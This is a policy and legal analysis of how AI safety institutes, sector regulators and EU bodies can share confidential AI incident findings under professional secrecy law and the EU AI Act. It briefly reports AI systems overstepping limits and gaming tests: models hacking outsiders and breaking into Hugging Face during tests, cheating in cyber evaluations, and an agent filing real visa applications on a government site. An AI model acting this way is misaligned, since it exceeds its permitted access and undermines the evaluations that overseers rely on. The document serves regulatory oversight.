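# Sharing AI incident and risk information between regulators with different mandates

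## Who learns of an AI failure, and why no one authority sees all of it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, such as a chatbot giving advice that injures a patient or a software agent deleting a company's code. Governments gather information about incidents, and about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, so that they can warn the public and correct faulty products. Several kinds of authority share this work, each with its own mandate, meaning the task and powers the law gives it. Most are also bound by professional secrecy, which forbids them and their staff to disclose what they learn in their work unless the law allows it. Information about one failure can therefore be split among several authorities, none of which has enough of it to act.

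The problem is sharpest with general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. One defect may surface as a medical problem in one product and a financial problem in another. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries. They expect knowledge of AI failures to be scattered along the supply chain, much as knowledge of pesticide poisoning is scattered among farm workers, poison control centres, hospitals and state governments. Users rarely report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a public agency 10% of the time. Developers still largely decide how, when and what to report when a model breaks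 out of its limits, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

### The authorities and how they find out

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and usually has no power to compel or punish developers. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The British institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. It learns of failures mostly by testing models for them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it models before release under voluntary agreements, the journalist Paul Sandle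 reported in August 2026. When it finds a failure, it can press the developer for a fix, brief ministers or publish its findings, but it cannot stop a release. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on national security, so the findings are more likely to reach a defence agency than a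 hospital regulator. Access also varies between institutes. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Unlike the institutes, it has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests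 for information*. It also receives complaints through three channels, which the European Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026): one for the public, one for whistleblowers and one for firms that build on someone else's model. The Commission promises to treat these submissions as confidential. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

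Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products obey the law, oversee most other AI systems on the EU market. They rely on inspections, complaints and reports from providers, and they can order a product off the market. Many of these authorities are barely in place. The Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for this work.

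Sector regulators oversee one field, such as banking, medicines or road vehicles, including the AI used in it. Their great strength is mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Sector regulators can also inspect firms, order recalls and take away licences. But mandatory reporting depends on how clearly the rule says what firms must hand over. When the American road safety regulator left it unclear which documents on defects carmakers had to submit, manufacturers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the disputed faults. Sector regulators also seldom see the AI model underlying a product. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, Figueiredo (2026) reports that financial regulators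 were asking for more information about the most advanced models in June 2026, while a growing list of financial firms already had access to Mythos.

Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal data. They learn of failures from complaints and from firms that must notify them of breaches, and they can fine a firm or order it to stop using the data. Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, confirmed that it was monitoring the cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models hacked outsiders during tests, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. Cybersecurity agencies receive reports of attacks and mostly respond with warnings and technical help. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA and two other federal bodies published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October 2026, days after a White House task force declared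 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. An official was still designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

American states can also collect reports of AI incidents. California has its own law on advanced models, Senate Bill 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's first year. Reporting to a state can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But reporting thresholds differ between jurisdictions. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified EU authorities, while California officials judged that the event fell below the state's reporting threshold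 (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*).

### Four kinds of information

These bodies hold different kinds of information, which affects how safely they can share it. An incident report describes harm that has happened, including who suffered it, when, and which system was involved. It often contains personal data and suggests that someone is liable.

Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are far more common than events that do cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Authorities are also least likely to hear of near misses, because mandatory reporting generally covers only severe harm. GovAI, a research organisation, wants legislators to extend the reporting duty to near misses.

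A test result records what a model did under set conditions, so to interpret it the recipient needs to know the model's version, the instructions the testers gave it and whether its safeguards were on. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, but this doesn't show how often the models would cheat when customers use them. Tests can also have effects outside the test environment. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The test had become something close to a near miss, and Anthropic itself reported it to the government.

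The last kind of information is an official's judgement about risk, which covers how likely a failure is, how bad it would be and whether anyone should act now. A judgement rests on the other three kinds of information and on assumptions that the recipient may not share. The British institute does not aim to designate any system as "safe", according to its founding document, so a bank supervisor would be wrong to treat its risk estimate as an official verdict. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, puts risk estimates and the results of tests on released models in a "gray area" for exchange between institutes. She would share test results from unreleased models and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies with a few trusted allies at most. She would share definitions and testing standards by default.

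### Duty, permission, ban and use limit

A confidential finding is non-public information about a model's failure or risk that an authority gets through its official work. The authority that holds it can be in one of four legal positions towards another authority that might need it.

An authority that receives a report may have a duty to share it with other authorities, as under the EU AI Act for certain reports that concern fundamental rights. Such duties are less common than they sound, because most reporting duties in AI law bind companies, and a company's report can reach one authority without being passed to any other.

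An authority may have permission to share information but be free to decide whether to do so. Lawyers call the provision that grants this permission a gateway. It names a recipient to whom, or a purpose for which, the authority may disclose confidential information. The British institute's founding document similarly provides for information channels "on a voluntary basis" and commits the institute to sharing findings "appropriately" with regulators and others.

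An authority may be barred from sharing what it knows, usually because secrecy law applies and no legal gateway permits the disclosure. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement can have much the same effect. Outsiders can't distinguish an authority that is barred from sharing from one that chooses not to, so it is hard to say how often the law is the reason information isn't shared.

The law may also let an authority share information but restrict what the recipient does with it. A use limit allows the recipient to use the information only for certain purposes. In a well-known example from American aviation, pilots and others send safety reports to the space agency NASA, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. A related rule, originator consent, forbids the recipient to pass information on unless the authority that supplied it agrees.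 Different rules can apply to parts of the same file, so an authority may be allowed to share a summary but not the company secrets.

### Why different mandates are harder than different countries

Safety institutes in different countries run similar tests and use the results in similar ways, so an institute that receives another's results knows what they are for. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would share information on the capabilities of advanced models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*, and the British institute and CAISI have jointly evaluated the cyber capabilities of a model called Kimi K3. The main barrier between such institutes is the border. Thurnherr worries about leaks to rival states, and the Mythos case shows how few foreign bodies may get to see a sensitive model.

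An institute may struggle to share a finding with a bank supervisor in the same city, because the two may not agree that harm has occurred. Wei and Heim note that safety (protecting people from the system), security (protecting the system from people) and rights developed as separate fields, often with separate regulators, and that most reporting systems do not accept both safety and rights incidents. A medical regulator counts injuries, while a data protection authority can find a serious breach where nobody was physically hurt. When manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform X in connection with its AI tool Grok, the European Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The choice of law determines what information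 investigators ask for and how they may use it.

Agencies also differ in how soon they have reason to share information. News of an unpatched security hole helps attackers, so a cybersecurity agency has reason to withhold it until a fix exists. Safety failures in AI models are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, and Wei and Heim consider sharing information about them critical to learning. A delay that is prudent for one agency can therefore leave another without a warning it needs.

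The hardest disagreement is over how to treat developers. The AI Security Institute lists "close collaborations with AI companies" among its assets, since these give it access that no statute provides. The Commission can be sterner. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it was high time for providers "to get their house in order", and he named recall of a model as a possible measure (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If an institute passes a finding to an enforcer, what the developer shared voluntarily becomes evidence against it, and the developer may share less next time. Thurnherr names this loss of trust as a main risk of sharing too widely. Wei and Heim likewise find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment.

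This argument is strong, but it depends on access being voluntary. Thurnherr concedes that a good relationship with companies would matter less to an institute that could compel access, and the Commons committee lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Keeping institutes separate from enforcers also has a drawback. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, finds that the AI Security Institute's work remains disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Regulators are also not always eager to receive incident reports, because a large number of them can reflect badly on the agency that was supposed to prevent the incidents.

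### An invented example: the triage tool and the bank adviser

In this fictional case, an AI safety institute in an EU country tests a general-purpose model under a confidential agreement with its developer, an American company. In short conversations the model gives the proper safety warnings, but by about the fortieth message it begins to leave them out. It stops telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, or a saver that an investment can lose value. The model is already on sale. A hospital uses it in a triage tool that advises patients how urgently they need care, and a bank uses it to advise customers. The hospital, bank and institute are all in the same country, so no border separates the national authorities.

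| Who | What they know on day one | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | The test result, the conditions and the model version | Which products use the model, and whether anyone has come to harm |
| Developer | The result, which the institute has sent it, and the names of its business customers | What patients and savers have experienced |
| Maker of the triage tool | Which model the tool uses, and its own tests, all on short conversations | The institute's result |
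| Hospital | Two patients arrived dangerously late after long exchanges with the tool | That the model may be the cause |
| Medical device regulator | The tool's approval file | The test result and the two late arrivals |
| Bank | Several complaints about losses on risky funds | That the complaints may share a cause with events at a hospital |
| Banking supervisor | The bank uses an AI adviser, and complaints have risen a little | Which model the adviser uses |
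| Market surveillance authority | Both products are on the market | That they share a model, and that it has a defect |
| AI Office | The developer's technical documentation | The test result, and events at the hospital and the bank |
| Data protection authority and cybersecurity agency | Nothing: nobody has reported a data breach or an attack | That there is anything to ask about |

The institute has a test result, and the hospital has recorded two probable incidents as ordinary delays. To warn the right regulator, an official at the institute would first have to learn that the triage tool exists and uses this model. The developer could tell her, but it has also promised its customers confidentiality, and it has the most to lose if she finds out.

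## What professional secrecy law allows regulators to pass on

If the official at the institute finds out which hospital uses the model, she then has to check whether the law allows her to tell the medical device regulator. Most of the general law on this comes from finance and competition, where regulators have held companies' secrets for decades and have often had to defend their refusals to disclose them in court. Those laws do not bind an AI safety institute, but Article 78 of the EU AI Act has a similar structure, so the older judgments are a good guide to how a court would read it.

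### What counts as confidential

The leading judgments interpret the EU's 2004 Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID). Article 54 forbids financial supervisors to divulge confidential information "to any person or authority whatsoever", apart from listed exceptions. A supervisor therefore needs an exception even to share such information with another regulator. The ban also binds former staff, as well as auditors and experts who work for the supervisor. MiFID II, the directive's successor, keeps the ban in similar words.

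The directive does not define "confidential", so supervisors could treat a whole file as secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this in *Baumeister* (2018). Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that ran a Ponzi scheme and became insolvent in 2005. He asked the German financial supervisor, BaFin, for audit reports, internal documents and correspondence about the firm, and BaFin refused. A German appeal court held that BaFin could withhold only trade secrets and other people's personal data, and had to identify each item. The Federal Administrative Court thought this too strict and asked the Court of Justice whether everything in a supervisor's file was confidential.

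The Court said no, holding that information is confidential only if it is not public and its disclosure would be likely to harm the interests of the person who supplied it, the interests of third parties, or the proper functioning of the system for supervising investment firms. The supervisor must apply this test when it examines the request, regardless of how it classified the document on receipt.

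Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the party relying on secrecy shows that they are still essential to its own or someone else's commercial position. This presumption does not apply to information that is secret for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy.

*Handle with Care* (2019), a commentary on the judgment, says it has consequences beyond finance. Under the judgment's test, the institute's finding is confidential because it is not public and disclosing it would probably hurt the developer's sales. The five-year presumption would be little help to an official who needs to give a warning, since the model may well be off the market by then. The institute's test questions could stay secret for longer because they are closer to a supervisor's methods.

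However, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Baumeister* that the directive only obliges supervisors to protect confidential information, and that member states may extend protection to the entire file. National law can therefore require a refusal that EU law does not. German secrecy rules also played a part in the Wirecard case. After *Baumeister*, BaFin issued guidance telling the departments that keep its files to check confidentiality, as a rule, for each document separately, which takes more work than a blanket refusal. It also recommended an inventory of the file.

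### The exceptions are a closed list

An official may disclose confidential information only under an exception provided by law. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule strictly in *Altmann and Others* (2014). The case also concerned Phoenix, whose fraud had affected about 30,000 investors and caused €600 million of damage. Two former executives had gone to prison. A group of investors asked BaFin for documents, and BaFin released some but withheld others, including a 2002 special audit report by Ernst & Young. The Frankfurt court that heard the case saw no reason to protect the secrets of a criminal enterprise.

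The Court of Justice disagreed. Article 54 lists all of its exceptions, and fraud is not one of them. There is an exception for cases under criminal law, but the investors had made their request after the convictions. Another exception covers bankrupt firms, but only if the information does not concern third parties, is disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, and is necessary for those proceedings. The investors did not qualify because they had made an administrative request for access. A regulator can therefore share information covered by professional secrecy only when an exception applies, however high the stakes.

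The Court also reads the existing exceptions narrowly. When an Italian bank went into compulsory liquidation in 2012, the deposit protection fund repaid only part of Enzo Buccioni's money. He asked the Banca d'Italia for documents about its supervision of the bank to help him decide whether to sue. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *National financial supervisory authorities may have an obligation to disclose information* (2018), a person in his position can obtain confidential information for legal proceedings that have not yet begun, but must specify what the proceedings are about and give precise and consistent evidence that plausibly suggests the information is relevant. The authority or court must weigh that person's interest against secrecy before it discloses each piece.

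Rights of defence can also override a supervisor's refusal to disclose documents. In 2010 the Luxembourg supervisor, the CSSF, decided that a man known as DV was no longer trustworthy and had to resign as a director. It relied partly on his role in Luxalpha, a company allegedly involved in Bernard Madoff's fraud. DV asked for documents from the CSSF's investigation of Luxalpha and its bank, UBS, but the CSSF refused, citing professional secrecy. In *UBS Europe SE and Alain Hondequin and Others v DV and Others* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the criminal law exception to secrecy did not apply, because it covers only proceedings and sanctions under national criminal law. But the Court also held that a national court must check whether the documents are objectively connected to the complaints against him and, if they are, weigh the interest in keeping each document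 secret against his rights of defence.

This affects what one authority can promise another. If a medical regulator relies on an institute's finding to take a product off the market, the manufacturer may ask to see the finding, and a judge may allow it. So the institute can't guarantee the developer that the finding will stay within government.

### Gateways between authorities

All four cases concerned private people who wanted to see a supervisor's file. The exceptions for exchange between authorities, known as gateways, are more generous. MiFID's Article 58 requires the financial supervisors of different member states to supply one another "immediately" with the information they need for their duties. Article 54 also allows exchange under other EU directives on banks, insurers, pension funds and similar institutions. According to a document published by the Court of Justice of the European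 Union, the EU first harmonised bank supervisors' secrecy in 1977 to encourage them to cooperate. A supervisor is more willing to send a file abroad if it knows that the recipient must keep it secret.

The list of directives covers only finance, so a banking supervisor that learned of a faulty AI adviser could not rely on it to inform a medical regulator. The supervisor could still send a summary that identified nobody, because the ban does not cover such summaries. But a report that "an AI system has stopped giving warnings" is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know which system it is, and naming the model would usually identify its developer.

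Article 54(5) is less noticed but more promising. It allows supervisors to pass on confidential information under national law, provided that the information did not come from another member state's supervisor. A national legislature can therefore let a supervisor share information it gathered domestically with a hospital regulator. When authorities in one country cannot tell each other about a domestic case, the obstacle may be a national law that their parliament could change.

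Even within finance, Smits and Badenhoop (2019) found in *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy for Financial Sector Supervisory Authorities* that secrecy provisions for banking, securities and insurance are "similarly worded, but differ in substance". MiFID II allows for the requirements of national criminal and tax law, while the corresponding articles for banks and insurers mention only criminal law. Smits and Badenhoop propose a single EU regulation for all financial supervisors. Central Banking's *Ten legal gaps Europe's regulators must close* also argues that the inconsistent rules make it harder for supervisors and central banks to inform one another. These problems arise even though the bodies share a subject and have decades of practice. Medical, financial and AI authorities would have to exchange information under rules that legislators never meant to fit together.

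### Use limits and originator consent

Authorities that receive information are limited in how they may use it. Under MiFID, a financial supervisor may use it only for its duties under the directive. Any other authority may use it only for the purpose for which the sender supplied it, or in proceedings specifically related to that authority's functions. The sender can agree to wider use. When sending information, it can also prohibit further disclosure without its express agreement, a requirement known as originator consent. In *Baumeister*, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this requirement as a stricter protection that the court's two-part test does not affect. Each additional sender in a chain can therefore add its own veto over further disclosure.

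The classic case on use limits is the European Court of Justice's *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992). In 1988 a group of Spanish banks and their trade association notified the European Commission of their arrangements, hoping for clearance or an exemption under European competition law. They also answered the Commission's requests for information. The Commission sent copies to the national authorities, as the rules then required. The Spanish competition authority then brought a case against the banks under Spanish law over their services and commissions. The banks argued that the information from the Commission had prompted the case, and that Spain had no right to use it.

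The Court largely agreed with the banks and held that Spain could not use the documents as evidence. Professional secrecy restricts use as well as disclosure, so an authority that lawfully holds information may not use it for a different purpose unless an express provision allows this. A company that answers a request is entitled to know why the authority is asking, so that it can defend itself. The notifications were voluntary, and companies that made them gained protection from fines for later conduct. That protection would lose much of its value if national authorities could punish companies based on their own notifications.

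But the Spanish authority could use the information as a clue when deciding whether to open a case. The Court did not expect officials to suffer "acute amnesia", a phrase it took from the Commission and the referring Spanish tribunal. The authority then had to prove the facts with evidence gathered under its own law. It also had to keep the documents confidential, including from other national authorities.

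This distinction between a clue and evidence could suit AI well. The medical regulator could use an institute's finding to decide where to look, then test the triage tool and demand the manufacturer's records under its own powers. Nobody would use what the developer had shared voluntarily as evidence against it. That might not reassure the developer, because the banks complained that a tip had started the case, and they lost on that point. The compromise would work only if a gateway let the finding reach the regulator and the regulator could gather its own evidence.

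Legislators can change the outcome, as the EU did when it replaced the 1962 regulation that governed the Spanish case. Article 12 of the new regulation, Regulation 1/2003, contains the kind of express provision that the Court had found missing. It lets the Commission and national competition authorities exchange confidential information and use it in evidence, within limits tied to the subject of the original inquiry.

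### Meta and the German competition authority

Those competition authorities shared a field of law. The leading case on authorities with different mandates is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Facebook's terms required users to accept that Meta would collect data about their activity on other websites and apps, and on other Meta services such as Instagram, and link it to their accounts. In February 2019 the German competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, prohibited Meta from making this a condition of using Facebook in Germany, and from processing the data without consent. It reasoned that Meta had abused a dominant position, partly because the practice conflicted with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

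Meta challenged the decision. The Federal Cartel Office is not a data protection authority, and Meta's lead supervisor under the GDPR is in Ireland. A court in Düsseldorf therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR.

The Court held that it may, if it needs the finding to establish the abuse. The two kinds of authority have different tasks, and a competition authority that notes a breach in passing does not take over the data protection authority's job. No EU law laid down how the two should cooperate. The Court therefore relied on the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges national authorities to assist one another in carrying out EU law. From that general duty it derived a procedure:

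1. The competition authority must find out whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct, or on similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, though it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It must consult the data protection authority if it is unsure what an earlier ruling covers, or if that authority is examining the same or similar conduct. It must also do so if nobody is investigating but it believes that the company is breaking the GDPR.
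3. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. It must supply information it holds that could settle the doubts or, where appropriate, say whether it intends to begin the GDPR's own cooperation procedure.
4. If the data protection authority has no objection or fails to reply in a reasonable time, the competition authority may carry on.

The Federal Cartel Office appeared to have done enough, though the Court left the final check to the German judges. In October and November 2018, before its decision, the Office had contacted the federal and Hamburg data protection commissioners and the Irish authority. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and raised no objection.

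The procedure prevents one authority from blocking another by staying silent, which is valuable where agencies are slow or short of staff. It also entitles the authority that asks to an answer. But the duty begins when one authority wants to apply the other's law, so it does not require a data protection authority to warn a competition authority that has not asked. The official in the example has this problem, because the medical regulator does not know there is anything to ask about. The Court also did not discuss how the duty to supply information fits with professional secrecy.

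German law had already dealt with secrecy between these bodies. Paragraph 50f of the German competition act lets competition, data protection and consumer authorities, among others, exchange information they need for their tasks, including personal data and trade secrets, and use it in their proceedings. This short provision is a working example of a gateway across mandates, but other countries may have nothing like it. Van de Waerdt (2023) argues that the Court's reasoning could extend to the European Commission. That would matter for AI because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

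### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain puts the same elements into one statute. Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and others to disclose confidential information without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. The ban also binds anyone who obtains the information from them, even indirectly.

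The British definition of "confidential" differs from the one in *Baumeister*. It covers information about anyone's business or other affairs that the authority received for its functions under the Act, unless the information is already lawfully public or is a summary that identifies no one. Information can therefore be confidential even if disclosing it would hurt nobody. But the definition only covers what an authority "received". On that wording, an official's own conclusion falls outside the ban unless it reveals what a firm told her.

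Section 349 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* permits a disclosure of confidential information that helps someone carry out a public function, if Treasury regulations allow it. The regulations can require consent or restrict how the recipient uses the information. The main regulations, made in 2001, list the bodies that may disclose and receive information. The Treasury revised these lists in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) (Amendment) Regulations* (2014). The 2001 regulations also include a provision restricting use, as the contents list in Better Regulation's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* (2001) shows. The system is inflexible for an official whose intended recipient is not listed, but ministers can add a body by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament.

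Under British law, different secrecy rules can also apply to information held by the same authority. Section 348 does not apply to information that the Financial Conduct Authority receives for its competition work, which falls under the Enterprise Act 2002 instead. Two teams at the authority may therefore have to use different gateways to send similar documents to the same recipient.

MiFID's secrecy article leaves penalties to national law. In Britain, unlawful disclosure is a crime under section 352 of the Act, punishable by up to two years in prison. Breaking a use limit in the regulations is a separate, lesser offence. Officials have a defence if they had no reason to suspect that the information was confidential and took all reasonable care.

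American law is less unified. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for employees of any federal agency, including CAISI staff and bank examiners, to disclose trade secrets and similar business information unless the law authorises it. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency's own regulation can provide the authorisation if Congress gave the agency power to make it.

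American judges developed the bank examination privilege so that bank supervisors could withhold their opinions and recommendations about a bank from people in litigation. It does not protect purely factual material, and a judge can set it aside for good cause. The privilege does not prohibit agencies from exchanging information with each other. Congress has also provided that a federal banking agency keeps the privilege when it passes information to another federal agency, so the agency need not refuse to share for fear of losing the privilege in court.

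### How much secrecy the law requires

The main argument for secrecy is that firms will tell a supervisor more if they trust it to keep their secrets, and supervisors will tell each other more for the same reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this in *Altmann*, holding that without secrecy the information needed for supervision might not flow smoothly. Smits and Badenhoop add that secrecy protects public trust, because news of a supervisor's worries could start a run on a bank. Secrecy also protects the accused, who may otherwise have evidence they gave for another purpose used against them.

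The argument about candour is plausible, and it resembles the worry that developers will stop giving safety institutes access to their models. But the Court drew it from the directive's preamble and an earlier judgment, without evidence of how firms behave when supervisors share more information. The argument about bank runs is harder to apply to AI, although news of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers.

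Most of these reasons also count far more against publishing a finding than against passing it to another authority. Under MiFID, information remains subject to secrecy after a supervisor passes it on, and the use limit continues to protect the firm. A developer may still object that the recipient can punish it, but that is a stronger reason to negotiate the use limit carefully than to tell the recipient nothing.

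Critics also reply that regulators withhold more than the law demands. *Baumeister* supports them, because it found that BaFin could not treat its whole file as confidential under EU law. Supervisors can often ask for consent, remove names or send a clue without the underlying document. Smits and Badenhoop think the Court is moving towards openness too slowly. They cite Hüpkes, Quintyn and Taylor, who argued in a 2005 paper for the International Monetary Fund that supervisors' decisions and reasons should normally become public, even if only long afterwards.

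The penalties may make officials too cautious when they are in doubt. A British official who discloses too much can go to prison, but sections 348 and 349 contain no penalty for withholding information that a gateway would have allowed her to share. Legal texts cannot show whether officials actually reason this way, how often they use a gateway, or whether they know it exists. The judgments are also a skewed sample, because most come from cases brought by investors, bank customers and companies, while one regulator's refusal to share information with another seldom reaches a judge.

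## What the EU AI Act requires and permits

The fictional institute is in an EU country, so its official would look next at the EU AI Act, which covers both the model and the products built on it. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, like the maker of the triage tool. An organisation that uses the system in its work, like the hospital, is a deployer. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

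### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before most of the AI Act was due to take effect. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set out what their providers and deployers must do. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

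The amendment did not postpone Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Its formal starting date is still 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* states. But the article binds only those providers, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so it appears that nobody has to report under it before December 2027.

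Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The triage tool is already on sale, so if only private hospitals use it, its maker might never have to report under Article 73. Replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change, but the Act does not settle this.

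| Provision | Information it covers | When it takes effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Developers' reports on the most advanced general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Article 73 | Providers' reports of serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 75(3) | Model information that the AI Office supplies to a national authority | December 2027 or August 2028, because it concerns high-risk systems |
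| Article 77 | Files that fundamental rights bodies may see | August 2026 |
| Article 78 | Confidentiality | August 2025 |
| Article 79 | Notices to other member states about risky systems | August 2026, though many of the requirements to check come later |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes to the AI Act, warns that material from before 27 July 2026 is likely to give wrong deadlines. It also says it is misleading to describe the Act as delayed, because the rules on general-purpose models kept their dates and the AI Office gained powers.

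### Serious incidents under Article 73

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition therefore excludes near misses and test results that have not led to harm.

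The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or formed part of a "widespread infringement" (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states). The first report may be incomplete.

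The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This may be difficult for a company that builds on someone else's model, because the model's developer can update it without asking and the evidence may disappear.

An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 does not require authorities to inform the regulator of another sector, even if the same model is used there.

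Reporting duties under the AI Act are narrower where other EU law already requires reports. If providers of Annex III systems are subject to equivalent reporting rules, the Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, and those reports go to the national authority the member state has chosen for the purpose. This spares companies from filing twice, but reports of injuries and discrimination caused by the same device may go to different offices.

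Article 73 will not apply directly to some products. AI in cars and aircraft falls under those sectors' own laws, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add matching requirements, including on incident reports, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and asked for examples of how the reporting duty interacts with other reporting systems (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft is also meant to align EU reporting with international work such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from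 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued it by early December, and the postponement has made it less urgent.

Companies need the guidance because the definition is vague. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms undefined or barely described. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early study of the procedure, asks how companies can judge consistently whether an incident is serious, since that judgement determines whether they report it. If two providers use different thresholds, authorities will receive different numbers of reports about equally dangerous products.

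### Developers' reports on general-purpose models

Article 55, which already applies, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models and those with the widest reach. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Developers must send the report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The article does not specify when it is appropriate to tell a national authority, or which one, and it does not require the AI Office to pass the report on.

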